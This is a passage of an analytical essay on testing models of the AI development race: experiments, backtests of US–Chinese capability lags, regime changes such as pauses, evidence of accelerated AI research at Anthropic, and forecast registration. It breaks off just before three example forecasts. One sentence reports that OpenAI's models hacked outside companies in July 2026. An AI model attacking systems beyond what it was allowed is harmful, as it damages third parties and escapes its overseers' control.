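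Some simulated players may be unable to work out how moves affect the race. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game, it answered correctly 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on the effect of a move. They didn't give the seven main models this full test, and larger models may do much better, but researchers should check that a model can work out the effects of moves before interpreting its choices as strategy.

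Simulated players are still useful for finding confusing instructions or choosing which experiment to run. Hullman and colleagues describe how to combine them with human data. Suppose a model's Unsafe rate drops by 20 percentage points under a new rule across thousands of simulated races. If people play a random sample of those races and their rate drops by 12 points less than the model's did in the same races, the corrected estimate is a drop of 8 points. The method needs fewer people than an ordinary experiment, but only slightly fewer if the model's errors vary widely.

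### From a £2 prize to an AI developer

Small stakes are the most obvious weakness of the human experiment. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5 and could not lose their own money. Someone who ignores a 90% chance of losing £2 may still take a 10% chance of bankruptcy seriously, so the result doesn't show that AI developers ignore risk.

The kind of harm matters more for race models. In the experiment, a player could escape the setback by finishing second, so in the researchers' four-strategy model, the best strategy when the maximum risk is 90% is to stay deliberately half a step behind an Unsafe rival. Nobody can escape a shared catastrophe by finishing second. The experiment therefore gives no basis for choosing between Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a high shared risk restrains a leader, and models in which it doesn't.

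Companies and governments may also play differently from individuals. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (2012), a review of 25 years of experiments, found that groups come closer to the rational self-interest that game theory assumes than individuals do. An organisation might therefore play Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk is 10%, and respond more sharply than an individual would when the risk rises.

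There is some evidence that ordinary people can stand in for leaders in experiments. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz) describes Kertzer's comparison of 162 experimental effects in political elites and the public, of which only 19 differed significantly between the two groups. However, small samples of elites can hide real differences, and the comparison does not show how an organisation turns its members' views into a decision.

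Finally, the rules were fixed and both players knew them. The players saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas AI developers see much less of what their rivals are doing. AI developers can also negotiate, stop or face new regulation, none of which could happen in the game.

### A better experiment

Every participant in the 2026 experiment had a rival, and Unsafe moves would have paid more in each round even without one. The results therefore can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

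1. **Include people who play alone.** With the same payments for progress and the same risks, the difference between their choices and those of paired players would measure the effect of having a rival.
2. **Assign starting positions at random.** Some players would begin a step or two ahead, as in Kassab and Xie's races.
3. **Compare private with shared harm.** In half the races, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings.
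4. **Vary what players can see.** Some would see their rival's moves at once, some after three rounds and some never. This would test what Armstrong's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model predict about secrecy.
5. **Use teams and raise the stakes.** Some teams should include people who make safety decisions at work, and some races should have much larger prizes.
6. **Allow agreements.** Players could promise to play Safe, with and without a way to check.

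The researchers should run all the groups at the same time and register the analysis in advance. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just under five percentage points, and possibly more because partners influence each other. Testing every combination of these changes would be expensive, so they should start with the comparisons for which rival race models predict different results.

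### Assumptions to revise now

Modellers can already stop assuming that players always make the best choice, and assume instead that they are more likely to make choices that earn them more. The evolutionary model was badly wrong when earnings strongly guided its players, and Kassab and Xie cite a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues in which a theory that allowed for random errors fitted people's behaviour better than one that didn't. If modellers made this change, Fudenberg and Koh's sharp boundaries between racing and pacing might become gradual, so that a slightly higher hazard would make a pause more likely without guaranteeing it.

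Modellers who have each team choose its safety level once should at least try a version in which teams respond to a rival's last move. Moderate experimental evidence supports this, as do clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Simulations should also include different kinds of player, since identical players can reproduce average behaviour but miss the most reckless competitor, who may matter most when one disaster harms everyone.

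Modellers should keep an uncertain parameter for how a follower's risk-taking changes as it falls further behind, and should keep it separate from the follower's research spending. The parameter's range should include zero and negative values until somebody repeats the experiment with randomly assigned positions.

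## Backtesting a race model on 2022 to 2026

Experiments show how people behave in a race with fixed rules, but a model of AI developers also has to forecast what they do. A backtest against the record since 2022 has seven steps.

1. Fix the cut-off date by a rule, such as the first day of each quarter, so that nobody can pick a date that flatters the model.
2. Use only data that existed on that date, including the old versions of any scores that have since changed.
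3. Choose outputs that outsiders can observe, and name the source that will settle the result.
4. Write the forecast as a distribution, such as a 60% chance of a match by November and 90% by March.
5. Make the same forecast with simple rules, called baselines. The usual ones are that nothing changes and that the recent trend continues.
6. Score every forecast in the same way. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.
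7. Move the cut-off forward, add the new data, estimate the model again and repeat.

### Why the baseline matters

Economists learned the value of baselines from forecasting exchange rates. By the late 1970s they had several models that explained past rates reasonably well using money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of these models on the dollar's rates against the mark, the yen and the pound, and on its average rate against many currencies. They estimated each model on data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They then repeated the process through June 1981, adding one month of data each time.

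The baseline was a random walk, which forecasts that every future exchange rate will equal today's. The models were almost never more accurate. In one version of the test, the typical error in forecasting the dollar-mark rate a year ahead was 13% for the random walk and 15% to 18% for the three models. The random walk was a weak baseline, since its own typical error for the yen was 18%.

Meese and Rogoff also gave the models the actual later values of money supplies, interest rates and the other inputs, so bad forecasts of those inputs could not explain the failure. Race modellers can do the same. If a model given the true figures for computing power still predicts less accurately than a baseline, the fault lies in its account of competition.

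The result may be due to short records, which give poor estimates of a model's coefficients and so add errors to its forecasts. A crude rule that is roughly right avoids these errors because it has no coefficients to estimate. Race models often have as many parameters as exchange-rate models had, and a shorter record from which to estimate them.

Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, object that the random walk wins only when forecasts are judged solely by the size of their errors. A currency trader might care more about the direction of a change, which a random walk never predicts. But direction is a poor measure for forecasts of AI capabilities, because the best benchmark score almost always rises and any model that predicts growth will get the direction right.

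### Did China match o3 on time?

OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025. If Chinese developers always trail by seven months, a Chinese model should have matched it by 16 November. In the table that Epoch AI published in December, o3 scored 146.8 and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3.

The forecast missed under Epoch AI's one-point rule, but the shortfall was only half a point, or about 12 days of progress at the frontier's usual rate. The uncertainty ranges of the three best Chinese models all include 146.8.

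One of those three, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, came out on 25 July and also scored 145.3. If the published ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 42% chance that its true capability was within a point of o3's. If it was, China matched o3 after 3.3 months, and the seven-month forecast was much too late. Given these data, the forecast could have been either too early or too late.

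The May 2026 version of the index produces a third result. It puts DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, within a point of o3, so the forecast was off by only two weeks. The result also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's table dates the first publication of o3 to 20 December 2024, and a tester who counted from then would have forecast a match by July 2025.

I would count this as a miss for the exact date and as almost no evidence against a typical lag of about seven months.

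The forecaster was too certain, given that lags since 2023 had ranged from four to 14 months. A forecast with that range would have allowed for a match as late as June 2026.

### Removing information from the future

The forecast also used data that was not available in April 2025. The seven-month average covers 2023 to December 2025, so it includes the eight months after April, among them the months in which Chinese developers were trying to match o3.

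The next table uses Epoch AI's December 2025 scores and includes only completed lags. It starts with GPT-4 and lists each later American model, up to o3, that beat the previous one on the list by more than a point, along with the first Chinese model to come within a point of each. The last two columns show the lag a forecaster could have predicted on the day each American model came out, one from the average of all lags completed by then and the other from the latest match alone. Where one Chinese model matched two American ones, the last column averages the two lags.

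| American model | Release | First Chinese match | Lag in months | Forecast from average | Forecast from latest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 13.8 | None possible | None possible |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5.3 | None possible | None possible |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
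| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.5 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | None by mid-December 2025 | Over 8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The average lag known in April 2025 was 6.8 months, so the leak hardly changed the central forecast for o3. This was luck, because GPT-4's long lag pulled the average up. The other four completed lags averaged only five months, so a forecaster who thought GPT-4 was a special case would have expected a match by mid-September.

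The forecast should also include the two American models that China had not yet matched by 16 April 2025. At that point, o1 had gone four months without a match and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than one. Using the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to include cases whose outcomes are not yet known, the chance that a model stays unmatched for more than 7.1 months is 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 21%. The forecast for o3 is therefore a 58% chance of a match by late September and 79% by late November, with the remaining 21% spread out to June 2026.

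The 79% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.62 on the December 2025 scores, which show no match by mid-December, and 0.04 on the May 2026 scores, which show one. A change of about two points in one model's score was enough to move the forecast from much worse than a coin toss to excellent.

Even this forecast is not clean, because the scores themselves come from the future. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the index, appeared in December 2025. Epoch AI also anchors the scale to GPT-5, which came out four months after the cut-off, though this hardly affects the lags. Revisions to the underlying results matter more:

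- Epoch AI rescales results from an early version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, because about 40% of its questions turned out to have errors.
- It leaves out models with fewer than four test results, so a model might have no score for some time after its release.
- New tests change old scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven more tests now feed into the index.

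Meese and Rogoff avoided a similar leak by starting from unadjusted figures, because statisticians usually remove seasonal patterns from economic data using the whole series, including later months. The equivalent for AI is to refit the index using only test results that were public on the cut-off date.

Trends estimated after the fact also leak later information into a backtest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Nobody could have measured that change at the time. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend of about eight points a year would have underestimated the best score a year later by about seven points.

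### A race model against simple rules

Gan's full model describes a takeoff that hasn't begun, so there is no historical data to test it against. But testers can check its equation for the follower, which combines the follower's own research with diffusion.

The test below forecasts the best Chinese score on 16 November 2025 from a cut-off of 16 April. At the cut-off, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-R1, which scored 139.3, 7.4 points behind o3. The three versions of the equation have different amounts of copying, but each would produce a steady seven-month lag behind a leader gaining 1.25 points a month. As in Meese and Rogoff's test, all three use the leader's actual scores, which rose to 148.8 in June, 150.0 in August and 150.3 in October.

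| Forecasting rule | Forecast | Error (actual score 145.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 139.3 | 6.0 too low |
| Chinese gain of the past year continues | 152.2 | 6.9 too high |
| Constant seven-month lag | 146.8 | 1.5 too high |
| Equation, own research at 10% of leader's pace | 145.8 | 0.5 too high |
| Equation, own research at 50% | 146.6 | 1.3 too high |
| Equation, own research at 90% | 147.8 | 2.5 too high |

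All three versions easily beat the two standard baselines, but the constant lag was harder to beat. It uses one number and no theory, and it did better than the version with little copying and about as well as the middle one. A modeller who reported only the standard baselines could present all three versions as successes.

The version with the most copying came closest. This would matter if it held up, because a follower that depends on copying takes longest to catch a paused leader. But the forecasts differ by only two points, and the range for Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2. The seven-month lag and the leader's normal pace also come from later data. A tester would need many more cut-offs before using this result to estimate diffusion.

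### What strategic models predict

A follower's score is fairly easy to predict. The main claims of strategic models are about choices, and testing them requires first translating them into observable outputs. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Claim | Observable output | Forecast that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Distant followers reduce their effort | Capital spending | A developer more than 12 months behind spends less the following year |
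| Developers speed up after a rival's advance | Time to next major release | After a rival gains a three-point lead, a developer's next release comes 25% sooner than its two-year average |
| More competitors mean less safety effort | Days between the end of training and release | When a new company comes within six months of the leader, the average falls at existing developers |
| A credible commitment to safety slows rivals | Size of largest training runs | In the year after auditors confirm a leader's commitment, rivals' runs grow more slowly than before |

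Estimates of training compute offer another check on the claim about distant followers. When xAI released Grok 3, it scored below OpenAI's o1, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about five times as much compute to train it as OpenAI later used for GPT-5. This counts against models in which followers give up, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative and one training run is only part of a developer's effort.

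In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should slow down if one company can "convincingly commit" to more safety and caution, as the Harris School of Public Policy article puts it. If they don't slow down, a defender of the model can always reply that the commitment wasn't convincing. Testers therefore have to decide in advance what would count as convincing, such as confirmation by outside auditors.

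Some predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that "warning shots", disasters that don't threaten humanity's existence, will not deter developers from accelerating. In its model, a shared catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. But the prediction has no minimum size of disaster, measure of acceleration or deadline. After OpenAI's models hacked outside companies in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A critic of the paper could call the pause deterrence, and a defender could answer that the incident was too small to count or the pause too short to matter.

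A falsifiable version would predict that in the 12 months after an AI system causes at least $1 billion of damage, the leading developers' largest training runs grow at least as fast as in the 12 months before. If growth instead fell by half with no chip shortage to explain it, that would count against the model.

A different problem with Fudenberg and Koh's model is that it allows too many outcomes. Racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, and nobody has measured the risk. In the version closest to the real industry, where rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk and for any length of delay, so no amount of racing could contradict that version.

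The model's prediction about followers is easier to check. Under both its racing and pacing strategies, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed, so a clear follower that paused without having had an accident would count against both. But Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions firms could earn more by taking turns to develop. A firm waiting for its turn would look like a follower that had paused, so the tester has to specify which equilibrium is being tested before looking at the data.

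### How many observations there really are

The seven completed lags in the table of Chinese matches come from only five Chinese releases, all by DeepSeek or Alibaba. Without DeepSeek's models, the lag behind o1-mini would have been 7.6 months instead of 3.5, and the average of the seven lags would rise from 6.2 to 7.3 months. Testers should repeat a backtest with each developer left out in turn to see whether the result depends on one company.

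Developers also react to one another. When one finds a better training method, several others adopt it, so one discovery leads to several releases. If every pair of n observations has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 releases are about as informative as 3.1 independent ones, and 1,000 would be only as informative as 3.3.

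If lags have a standard deviation of three months, a tester who treats 30 releases as independent would calculate a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 months for the average lag. The correlation between releases widens that margin to 3.3 months, which is too wide to settle most of the questions about a pause.

There is even less evidence on how long a leading model stays ahead. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months. A race model calibrated in early 2024 on GPT-4's long lead would have badly overestimated every lead since.

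Overlapping forecasts add to the problem. Meese and Rogoff made more than 40 year-ahead forecasts for each exchange rate, but their test period contained only four separate years, and one surprise could spoil 12 forecasts in a row. Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), used a statistical test that remains valid when forecasts overlap, and found that the models did somewhat less badly. Monthly year-ahead forecasts of the AI race from 2022 to 2026 will cover about as few separate years, so the tester should report the number of separate periods next to the number of forecasts.

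### Models written after the events

Most of the race models in use today are from 2025 or 2026, when their creators already knew how the race had gone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* matches features of the current race to its assumptions and cites the resignations of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that developers trade safety for speed, so those resignations can't also be used to test the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers an explanation of why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it, but those leaders had been doing both for years before the model appeared, so it didn't predict their behavior.

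Hiding the 2022 to 2026 data from a model doesn't help much if the modeller lived through those years, because the equations already reflect what the modeller saw. Someone who had watched Chinese developers catch up repeatedly would be unlikely to write a model in which followers give up. A backtest can still expose a bad model, since failing to reproduce known events is a serious fault, but passing is only weak evidence that the model is good.

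Older models are better candidates. Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013 and Han and colleagues published theirs in 2019, so the events of 2022 to 2026 could not have shaped either one. The tester still knows those events, however, and could choose the outputs on which an old model happens to do well. One precaution is to derive the predictions from the old paper alone and fix the list before anyone compares it with the record. Testers should do the same for a rival model, using the same outputs and cut-offs.

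A strict test of a new model uses only events after its publication. Fudenberg and Koh's paper is dated 24 September 2026 and opens with Amodei's call for pacing, so the endorsements that followed his call are part of its background. Developers' actions from 25 September onwards can count as a test, and so far they provide a little over two months of evidence.

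## Checking whether the rules have changed

A good backtest shows that a model can forecast what developers will do if they keep competing as they did between 2022 and 2026. But governments mostly want race models to work out what would happen if they changed how developers compete. A pause agreement would be a regime change, meaning a change in rules, technology or incentives that alters the relationships a modeller found in past data. A model that has forecast well for years can fail after such a change.

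### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, the main statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that simulations with these models gave no useful information about the effects of such a policy, even though the models made good short-term forecasts.

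In Lucas's explanation, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what has happened to prices in general. When their price rises faster than expected, demand for the product may have grown, so they produce a little more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. If sellers expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above its trend. An economist who studied several such years would find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government aimed for 4% every year, sellers would come to expect 4%, and output would return to its trend.

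The strength of the link can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1/2. If erratic policy then triples σ², the ratio falls to 1/4, and the same surprise raises output half as much. The link weakens because sellers have learned that a price rise is probably just inflation, even though their preferences haven't changed.

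How people respond to a policy also depends on how long they expect it to last. Lucas reworked a study of investment tax credits that had treated each credit as permanent. If firms expect a credit to last one year on average, with five years between credits, it raises the amount of capital they want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, because they hurry to invest while they can. AI developers' response to a pause might vary just as much. They would probably keep buying chips if they expected the pause to end within a year, but not if they thought it was permanent.

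Lucas didn't dispute the models' forecasting record. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which kept the next forecast close but didn't show what a new policy would do. Similarly, a race modeller who updates their estimate of the follower's lag every quarter could predict the next Chinese model's score accurately and still be badly wrong about what a pause would do.

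### Looking for parameters that last

The usual solution is to estimate preferences and technology, which should stay the same when policy changes, and derive behaviour from them. In Lucas's inflation example, these include how easily sellers can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He added that outsiders can predict the response to a new policy only if the people affected understand it. A pause with published rules should therefore be easier to model than a series of improvised restrictions.

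A race model built this way would use how much a developer values winning and how much progress it gets from its computing power to calculate how fast it goes. Gan's model of three labs has this form, but he chose the contest's sensitivity to fit an assumption about behaviour, so that parameter is no more reliable than the assumption.

Critics of basing models on stable parameters doubt that economists know which parameters those are. *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money* (2012), a Noahpinion blog post, criticizes macroeconomists for settling the question by consensus instead of evidence. The stability of technology parameters is especially doubtful in an AI race, because AI may transform research. Lucas noted that technological change can shift a model's parameters even when policy stays the same.

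Other economists questioned how much the critique matters in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for his critique. They also illustrated a test called super exogeneity with an equation for the demand for money in Britain. The equation passed, meaning that its coefficients stayed the same when the process behind its inputs changed.

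In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the change in American monetary policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the link between inflation and unemployment until at least 1982. He did find a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A likely reason is that bond traders react to expected policy at once, while employers and workers revise wages slowly.

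The critique is therefore a reason to test each parameter rather than assume they will all change. But a pause would be a much bigger change than a new monetary policy, so the economic record offers race modellers little reassurance. The table sorts some common parameters by how well they might hold under four changes, based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Parameter | Pause agreement | Nationalisation | Tighter chip controls | Automated research |
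|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from a system of given capability | Stable | Stable | Stable | Probably stable |
| Progress gained from extra computing power | Stable | Stable | Probably stable | Likely to change |
| Value of winning compared with survival | Probably stable | Changes, as ministers replace shareholders | Probably stable | May change as the prize looks closer |
| Follower's own research speed | Near zero unless it cheats | Rises if the state pools computers | Falls | Rises by an unknown amount |
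| Diffusion rate | Rises if the terms open up research | Probably falls, through secrecy | Falls if copying needs scarce chips | Unknown |

The least stable parameters are in the last two rows, and they determine catch-up time. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. He also describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified pause between the United States and China that would make research transparent. Transparency could raise the diffusion rate, but Gan holds it constant. In the constant-speed version of the model, a secret project that is seven months behind and gets half its progress from its own research would catch up in 7.7 months instead of 9.7 if the terms of a pause doubled its diffusion rate.

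### Anthropic's faster progress

Automated research may already be changing the race. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

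METR guessed that AI help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reported.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, and Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time. Bot Mutiny gives METR's ratio of the new slope to the old one as 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

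Some observers wondered whether Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model instead of speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that reading but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The distinction matters for followers because, in the example above, diffusion would close half the extra gap from a single jump in 9.7 months, whereas a permanently faster leader would keep the gap wider.

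In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist challenged the claim that AI help caused the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the acceleration was one developer catching up, and it would be a mistake to expect further doublings as AI improves.

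METR had access to better evidence than its critics, so its estimate deserves more weight than theirs. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but its size is uncertain and its cause is even more uncertain.

### If the leader's speed doubles

A race modeller also has to know whether followers sped up, which METR's estimate for one company can't show. Take the earlier follower, which gains u units a month plus δ for each unit of the gap, but let the leader gain v units a month instead of one. The gap settles at (v − u)/δ. Dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag in months:

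(v − u)/(δv)

With a leader's speed v of 1, a follower's own research speed u of 0.5 and a seven-month lag, δ must be 1/14, or about 0.071. If only the leader's speed doubles, the lag settles at 1.5/(2/14), or 10.5 months. If the follower's own research speed doubles too, the lag settles at 1/(2/14), or seven months.

But the lag takes years to settle. The next table shows how it changes during that time and how long catching up would take if the leader stopped on each date.

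| Months since the change | Lag if only the leader speeds up | Lag if both do | Catch-up time if only the leader speeds up | Catch-up time if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 16.1 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 18.1 | 9.1 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 7.0 | 19.4 | 9.7 |

The lag falls at first even if only the leader has sped up. The follower is still covering ground that the leader crossed at its old speed, and the wider gap gives it more to copy. The lag doesn't return to seven months until almost ten months after the change. Anyone who watched only the lag would think the follower was catching up while the leader was pulling away.

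It is better to measure each side's speed in capability points. If only the leader has sped up, the follower gains 7.1 units in the first six months, and 9.6 if both have. That difference is about three points on Epoch AI's index, at the frontier's earlier pace of 15 points a year. Kimi K3's score was uncertain by about two points either way, so testers would need scores for several of the follower's models. They should also ask followers how much of their research is done by AI, since a change in u could show up there before it shows up in the scores.

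The frontier's acceleration in April 2024 shows how hard it is to tell from the lag whether only the leader sped up or both did. Assuming a seven-month lag beforehand and a doubling of the leader's speed, the example gives a lag in December 2025 of 8.8 months if only the leader sped up and 6.2 months if both did. The measured lag for that month was eight months or just over four, depending on the version of the scores.

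A follower might also speed up later than the leader. In Gan's full model, the follower's research becomes more productive as its own AI improves. If the follower in the example doubles its research speed when it reaches the capability at which the leader accelerated, it does so 5.9 months after the leader, and the lag still settles at seven months.

### Restrictions on chips and copying

The follower's parameters may be changing at the same time. Ahmed linked export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation to the warning that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The crackdown should lower δ. Chip controls mainly lower u, but they can also slow diffusion, because a developer needs computing power to reproduce a rival's method or train on its outputs.

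Even if the nine-month lag appears, we can't tell from the lag alone which change caused it. In the example, the lag would settle at nine months if δ fell by 22%, u fell by 29% or the leader moved 40% faster. The 40% figure matches METR's estimate with all developers' models included. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in 12.5 months in the first case and 14.4 months in the other two.

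These causes would be easier to separate if the restrictions began on different dates. Comparing skills, as in the earlier test for copying, would also help, because chip controls should slow the follower even on skills where it had nothing to copy. Testers could also compare Chinese developers with followers elsewhere that face neither restriction.

### Four checks in order

1. Split the sample at a date chosen for an outside reason, such as the start of an export rule, and estimate the parameters separately for each part. Then leave out one observation at a time. In the earlier table of Chinese matches, the first four completed lags average 7.6 months and the last three average 4.3. Without GPT-4, the first average falls to 5.5, so most of the apparent change comes from one model.
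2. Test for breaks at dates nobody chose in advance. The required evidence must be stronger here, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.
3. Refit the model after each shock. There will be few new observations, so the tester should first re-estimate only the parameters that the shock should have moved. After a crackdown on copying, for example, that means changing δ and leaving u alone, then checking whether the forecasts improve.
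4. Report forecasts under both the old and new values until the evidence favours one. Averaging them can hide a problem. At the moment when speeds double, the two catch-up times in the example are 9.7 and 5.7 months. Their average, 7.7, is above the flip value of 6.89 months in Gan's pause example, but one of the two forecasts is below it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example of the second check. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to scores on four measures of capability from before a cut-off date, then compared the curves' predictions with later scores, mainly over the following six months. It repeated this with later cut-off dates. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration and were usually best described by one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The fourth showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before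 reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break.

Testers should also check whether a change in a total's growth rate comes only from a shift in its parts' shares. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even without a change in either company's growth rate.

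### Why a break can stay hidden for a year

Suppose the leader releases a model every two months, and scores typically differ from the trend by two points. If progress doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 points a month, a tester who knows the old trend and the date of the change has about an 80% chance of detecting the new slope after six months. If progress speeds up by only half, that chance falls to about 29%, and it takes ten to twelve months to reach 80%. Outsiders also have to wait for models to be released, and the wait for Mythos was almost four months.

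Real delays have been longer. Epoch AI dated an acceleration to April 2024 using data that ran to December 2025. METR measured Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025 but published its estimate 13 months later. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not adequately support the company's conclusions, partly because Anthropic's staff survey was too small.

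Developers may know about a change before they describe it clearly in public. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

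A government that waited for a clear break in public scores could therefore keep using an outdated catch-up time for a year, more than half the length of the 18.9-month pause in Gan's example.

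## Registering forecasts and scoring them

A modeller whose forecast fails can always say that the rules of the race had changed, and sometimes that is true. Registering forecasts makes this excuse harder to use. To register a forecast, a modeller publishes a dated prediction, including its probabilities and the rules for judging the result, before anyone knows the outcome.

Modellers who don't register their forecasts can refit a model after a surprise and present the new version as what they meant all along. They can also report the forecasts that came true and leave out the others, or decide afterwards what "slowing down" meant. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions for their experiment on the AI race, so readers can tell that both failed. Registration also avoids the main weakness of backtests, that most modellers already know what happened.

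Researchers who forecast wars have registered forecasts from many models at once. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) described 24 entries to a forecasting contest and the rules for scoring them. It came out in the first month that the forecasts covered. Hegre and colleagues compared it to a pre-analysis plan, in which scientists state how they will analyse their data before they see it.

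### What an entry needs

An entry should name the exact version of the model and its parameter values. The score depended on the version when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project had shared an erroneous graph of how long a coding task AI systems would be able to complete. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model itself.

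Every probability needs a record of the date it was given. For example, OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest was collecting forecasts for 2025. The best score on one coding test rose from 55% to 72%, as Epoch AI notes in its analysis of the survey, so people who answered after the announcement had different information from those who answered before it.

The entry also has to name the source that will settle the result. For a 2025 question about deaths in Sudan, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open named the database, listed the settings to use and gave the earliest date for looking up the answer.

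Finally, a modeller should decide in advance how to treat questions whose subject is dropped or changed, including when to void them. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so AI Digest voided the question. In July, a major update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, but AI Digest still counted its question about that test.

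Suppose a modeller files these three entries on 1 January 2027. The probabilities are illustrative.

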